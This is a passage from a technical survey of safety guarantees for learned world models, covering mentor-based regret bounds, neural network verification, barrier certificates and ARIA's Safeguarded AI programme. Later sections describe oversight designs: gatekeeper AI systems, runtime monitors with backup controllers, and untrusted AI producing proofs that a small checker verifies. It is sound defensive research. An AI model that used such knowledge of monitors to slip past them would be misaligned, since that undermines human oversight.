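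The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm, but it asks the mentor for help when the current state is unlike any it has asked about before. This requires a measure of similarity between states and the assumption that what the mentor does in one state is a good guide to what to do in similar ones. At the depot where drivers leave the truck's doors unlocked, the agent would ask once and see the driver load the package. It would then have the record that the SAM planner could not produce for itself.

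Plaut and colleagues measure regret, the difference between the mentor's expected total reward and the agent's when both start from the same state. If the agent crashes early, its regret includes all the reward the mentor would have earned afterwards. Some earlier definitions compare the two only in the states the agent reaches, so an agent that has already crashed can count as successful.

Under their theorem, both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps, T. The average loss per step and the share of steps with a question therefore approach zero, but the total number of questions has no fixed limit. If that number grew as T^(3/4), for example, the agent would ask 1,000 questions in the first 10,000 steps (10%) and about 32,000 in the first million (3%).

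Progress can be very slow when many features describe a state. The regret bound over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions. Ignoring constants, reducing the average regret to 0.1 takes 10,000 steps with one dimension and 10²² with ten. The theorem concerns expected reward, so it does not rule out a disaster in a particular run.

### How these guarantees compare with soundness

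| Method | What it guarantees | Where it applies | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM learning | Every permitted plan runs as predicted | Every state where the model permits an action | The rules fit the language; observations are correct |
| MOReL | The model overrates a policy by a limited amount at most | Every policy | No inaccurate prediction counts as known |
| MOPO | The penalised model never overrates a policy | Every policy | The penalty never underestimates the error |
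| Conformal prediction | The error stays within the bound at a chosen rate | Cases like the calibration data | New cases come from the same source |
| Brogat-Motte and colleagues | Approved controls are probably safe at each moment | Controls the learner has approved | Smooth dynamics; a safe start; resets |
| Plaut and colleagues | Average regret and the share of questions approach zero | States the agent meets over a long run | A mentor; similar states call for similar actions |

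Like soundness, and unlike the conformal bound, the theorems behind MOReL and MOPO hold no matter how hard the planner searches. But they require a reliable bound on the model's error in states absent from the data, and an ensemble can't provide one.

An assumption about smoothness can limit the model's error near recorded transitions. Suppose the environment is deterministic, and changing the state or action by a small amount changes both the true and the predicted next state by at most L times that amount. If the model's error on a recorded transition is e, its error at a distance r from that transition is at most e + 2Lr. If e is 1 cm, L is 1 and r is 5 cm, the limit is 11 cm, and MOPO could use it as u in the version of its theorem that measures error as a distance. Formal verification can establish L for the network, but L remains an assumption for the environment, where it can be very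 large, for example when a cup is about to tip over.

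## Can an expressive model be formally verified after it is learned?

A guarantee about a plan made in a learned model combines two claims:

- Inside the model, the plan or controller never reaches an unsafe state.
- The real environment stays close enough to the model's predictions for this to remain true.

Formal methods can prove the claim about the model. The claim about the environment always rests on data or assumptions.

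*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a proof inside a model. A robot moves on a grid with forbidden cells and sees only the colour of its own cell. Each move succeeds 90% of the time, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. One controller moves right three times and then moves up and down between safe cells. It avoids the forbidden cells forever with probability at least 0.9³, or 72.9%. A model checker, a program that analyses all possible runs of a finite model, can verify such a figure in time polynomial in the sizes of the model and the controller. Finding a controller is much harder, because no algorithm can decide in every case whether one exists that meets a required level of safety.

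The 72.9% figure assumes that each move succeeds 90% of the time. If the real floor is slippery and moves succeed only 80% of the time, the robot completes its three moves 51% of the time, even though the proof is correct. Chakraborty and colleagues start from a given model, and they note that the user of a learned model must also show that it conforms to the real system.

The definition of "unsafe" can be wrong too. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, distinguishes verification, which shows that a system meets its specification, from validation, which ensures that the specification and the system meet people's needs. In the earlier truck example, leaving the closed street out of the specification would be a failure of validation.

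### Following a set of states through a network

An ordinary rollout predicts one state at a time. Verification follows the whole set of states that the system could be in. If f is the learned model and π the controller, the system moves from state x to g(x) = f(x, π(x)), and a set of states Xₜ becomes

Xₜ₊₁ = g(Xₜ)

For a fixed plan, the planned action replaces π(x). According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), computing this set exactly is generally intractable for neural networks, so verifiers compute a larger set that contains it. If the larger set avoids all unsafe states, so does the exact set; otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

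Suppose a network predicts how far a truck will be from the centre of its lane, in metres, from its current offset x. It has two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x + 10)

h₂ = max(0, 0.5x + 10)

x′ = h₁ − h₂

The function max(0, z), called a ReLU, is common in neural networks. Both neurons have positive outputs for the offsets in this example, so x′ = 0.5x and the offset halves at every step.

The simplest verification method, interval arithmetic, computes a range for each neuron separately. If the truck starts within 1 m of the centre, h₁ lies between 9 and 11 and h₂ between 9.5 and 10.5. The method concludes that x′ lies between 9 − 10.5 = −1.5 and 11 − 9.5 = 1.5. Neither extreme can occur, because h₁ is 11 only when x is 1 and h₂ is 9.5 only when x is −1. The next step starts from the inflated range, so the bound keeps growing:

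| Step | Largest offset in the model | Bound from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 m | 1 m |
| 1 | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 2 | 0.25 m | 2.25 m |
| 5 | 0.03 m | 7.6 m |

If the lane ends 2 m from the centre, the method can't prove that the truck stays in it for even two steps.

Better verifiers express each neuron's bounds as linear functions of x. In this example, that gives h₁ = x + 10 and h₂ = 0.5x + 10, so the difference is exactly 0.5x. The method loses precision when a ReLU's input z could be either negative or positive. For z between −1 and 1, the tightest straight-line upper bound on the ReLU equals 0.5 at z = 0, where the ReLU's output is 0. A verifier can remove this gap by treating negative and positive z as separate cases, but n such neurons can require 2ⁿ cases, or about a billion for 30 neurons.

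No known method avoids this growth for every network. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input within given linear limits whose output violates a given linear condition. Running the network on an input easily shows whether that input causes a violation, but unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time method can always determine whether such an input exists. Longer plans make the problem larger, since a 20-step rollout of a network with 1,000 neurons amounts to one network with 20,000.

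Early tools often produced bounds that were much too wide, according to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026). Current verifiers handle large networks, but *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) points out that they were designed for single evaluations of a network, not for systems that change continuously over time. Engineers therefore mostly use reachable sets to check a system after training. The paper's software computes these sets during training and planning, so training can favour models that are easy to verify and the planner can take the sets into account when comparing actions.

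Camera-based world models are also difficult to verify because their features aren't labeled with what they represent. Nobody knows which values mean "the cup is broken", and without a definition of the unsafe set, a verifier has no safety property to check.

#### From the model to the real truck

A bound on the model's error would extend the proof to the real environment. Suppose the real offset is always within 0.1 m of the predicted one. The verifier then adds 0.1 m at every step, and the largest possible offset goes from 1 m to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 m, approaching 0.2 m. The accumulated error stays bounded because the controller halves earlier errors at each step.

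The proof now covers the real truck, provided the 0.1 m figure is correct. Conformal prediction can supply such a figure, but it allows for a chosen rate of misses and applies only to cases like those in the calibration data.

### Barrier certificates

Following sets of states proves safety for a limited number of steps. A barrier certificate can prove it for all time. It is a function B that gives every state a number and meets three conditions:

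- B(x) ≤ 0 for every possible starting state.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- Whenever B(x) ≤ 0, the next state also satisfies B(g(x)) ≤ 0.

The system starts in the region where B is at most zero, and no step can take it out of that region, so it never reaches an unsafe state. For the truck, B(x) = |x| − 1 works. It is at most zero within 1 m of the centre and positive beyond the lane's edge at 2 m. If B is at most zero, it remains so after the offset halves.

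This certificate also tolerates model error. From an offset of 1 m, the model predicts 0.5 m, so the real truck stays within 1 m as long as each prediction is off by at most 0.5 m. The model has to be this accurate only within 1 m of the centre, because the truck never leaves that range. The simulation lemma, by contrast, needed an error limit for every state, and its bound grew with the horizon.

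For random systems, the certificate instead limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Suppose a function V is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and never increases on average from one step to the next. Then the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most V's initial value. If V starts at 0.01, that probability is at most 1%.

For complicated systems, researchers train a neural network to serve as the certificate. A verifier checks whether the certificate's conditions hold in every state, and if a condition fails, it returns a counterexample for further training. This method is appealing because checking a certificate takes far less work than finding one, according to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme. An untrusted AI system can search for the certificate as long as the program that checks it is small and reliable.

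Delgrange (2026) is more cautious in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, writing that such methods today either need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, need complete knowledge of the dynamics, or do not scale to large environments.

### Finite models with a measured error

A learner can also replace a complicated environment with a finite one that a model checker can analyse. A neural network assigns each observation to one of finitely many states, and the learner estimates the transition probabilities between them. In Delgrange's example, a warehouse robot has to deliver a package without hitting workers or other robots. The model checker could compute the probability of a collision within 20 steps.

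To relate this figure to the real warehouse, the user can run the controller there and record how well the model predicts each transition. One simple measure is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the state that actually followed. If this averages 0.1% per step, the model's collision probability over 20 steps is off by at most 20 × 0.1%, or 2 percentage points. If the model checker computes 1%, the real probability is at most 3%, plus a small allowance for the limited number of test runs.

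Test runs could also measure the collision rate directly, without a model. But with the model, the same error measurement covers any other 20-step specification that its states can express, such as staying out of a certain corridor.

The measured error can be much too high. A perfect model of a coin toss gives each side a probability of 50%, so its measured error is 50%. Delgrange calls current estimates of this kind of error conservative. These estimates also often assume a fixed set of data or a fully explored environment, and neither assumption holds while an agent is still learning. If the robot has trained in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut, its training data doesn't include the forklifts there, so the verifier should mark that route as uncertified.

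Delgrange proposes "foundation world models", general-purpose models that would keep track of their own reliability and let a verifier check new tasks. Some of the parts exist:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Finite models with a measured error | Exist, with the limits above |
| Accepting a new policy only if it is better under every model that fits the data | Works for small environments; theorems for neural networks exist, but no practical algorithm that plans with the model |
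| Neural certificates | Exist, under strong assumptions |
| Error estimates that adjust as the agent explores | Proposed |
| A language model that writes a formal model of an unfamiliar environment and corrects it with a verifier's feedback | Proposed as a complete system |

The last proposal resembles the code world models described earlier, but it would use a model checker instead of recorded tests. The checker would find contradictions between the program and its specification, but finding where the program is wrong about the environment would require new observations.

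### Are the assumptions too restrictive?

Ghosh argues that engineers solved part of this problem decades ago with reduced-order models, which compress a physical system into a few numbers. One such model predicted air temperatures in a data centre by summarising readings from about 100 sensors in at most ten numbers. The system calculated an error limit before using each prediction. The limit was a few percent within the range of the recorded data and about 10% outside it, and the system flagged predictions beyond some tens of seconds as unreliable. In tests on real equipment, it reduced cooling energy by tens of percent.

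According to Ghosh, no accepted method gives a neural world model a comparable error limit for each prediction. The most rigorous result he finds is a 2026 theorem about LeJEPA, a method for training encoders. Under this theorem, the learned features capture the environment's true variables, up to a linear transformation, if those variables have a Gaussian distribution and change according to a fixed rule with added noise. Ghosh considers these assumptions nearly as restrictive as the linear ones behind the classical guarantees. The theorem also does not limit the error of any particular prediction.

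This criticism of that theorem is fair, but it does not apply to every guarantee for learned models. The method of Brogat-Motte and colleagues assumes smooth dynamics, a much weaker condition than linearity, but it needs many test runs. Ghosh's paper is also a single-author position paper with no new experiments and some unfinished references.

Classical models fail on strongly nonlinear systems and need new measurements for every building, so Ghosh suggests combining them with neural models rather than going back to them. A neural model would propose actions, and a reduced-order model would approve or reject them within the range where its error limit holds. Validating a language model's plans in a SAM model works the same way. This approach works only for actions that the simpler model can describe.

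### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 colleagues proposed making such proofs a general strategy for AI safety. Their approach, "guaranteed safe AI", has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world.
- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model.

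The world model does not have to be a neural network. People could write it with help from AI, as with the generated planning models described earlier.

The approach is appealing because a proof covers every situation in the model, including the rare ones that tests miss and planners find. People can also check the proof without trusting the AI system that produced it. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) originally planned to build a "gatekeeper" on this basis, an AI system that would limit the risks of other AI agents. ARIA aimed for safety guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

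Past work on verified software gives some reason for optimism. Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, cites an American military research programme that used formally verified components, including the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system. These components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

#### Modelling the physical world

A proof about software can start from the exact code, but a hospital or a road has no equivalent. *Towards Safe World Models* notes that a physics simulator may come with explicit conditions under which it is valid, whereas a learned simulator depends on its data and how well it generalises. Ghosh adds that the most informative data about critical systems would come from faults and overloads, which careful operators avoid.

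Ammann's plan addresses this by including uncertainty in the model. If a probability is unknown, the model can allow a range of values, and the proof has to hold for all of them. During operation, a monitor compares new observations with the model, and a backup controller can take over if they disagree. But wider ranges make it harder to prove that any useful action is safe, and a monitor may notice an error only after the system has acted on it. For fields such as climate science and epidemiology, Ammann suggests that the aim may have to shift from proving a model correct to checking that it is consistent.

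#### The size of the proofs

Ammann accepts that proving software correct has historically scaled poorly with the software's size, and that an ordinary proof for a power grid under neural control may be infeasible. She argues that AI agents can do most of the work, and that certificates are easy to check once found. Her plan leaves open how much this helps. The NP-completeness result still applies in the worst case, but it doesn't rule out short proofs for systems that engineers design to be verifiable.

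#### Unstated assumptions

As AI systems take over the proofs, more of the remaining risk lies in the specification and the assumptions. Ammann makes the same point and wants tools that show people hidden assumptions, unusual cases and counterexamples. Such tools can examine only what the model contains, so they would not reveal a missing fact such as the truck's weight limit.

### ARIA's programme in 2026

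ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme, began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. It originally had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning, and applications. ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation for the machine learning, but has since cancelled that part and moved the money to the tools. Dalrymple, who led the programme at first, is now its technical adviser, and Ammann is its director.

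ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems and turned its main focus to cybersecurity. Existing projects continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team interviewed more than 80 professionals and built a library of mathematical models of their processes.

ARIA and Ammann give two reasons for the changes. First, general AI systems improved faster than either expected, so it made more sense to build tools for those systems than to train specialized ones. Second, the original plan relied on powerful AI being available only through gatekeepers. ARIA now rejects the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and Ammann thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

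Neither reason is evidence that the mathematics fails. But under the new focus, the programme will mostly test the approach on software, where the model can be almost identical to the system it describes. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.
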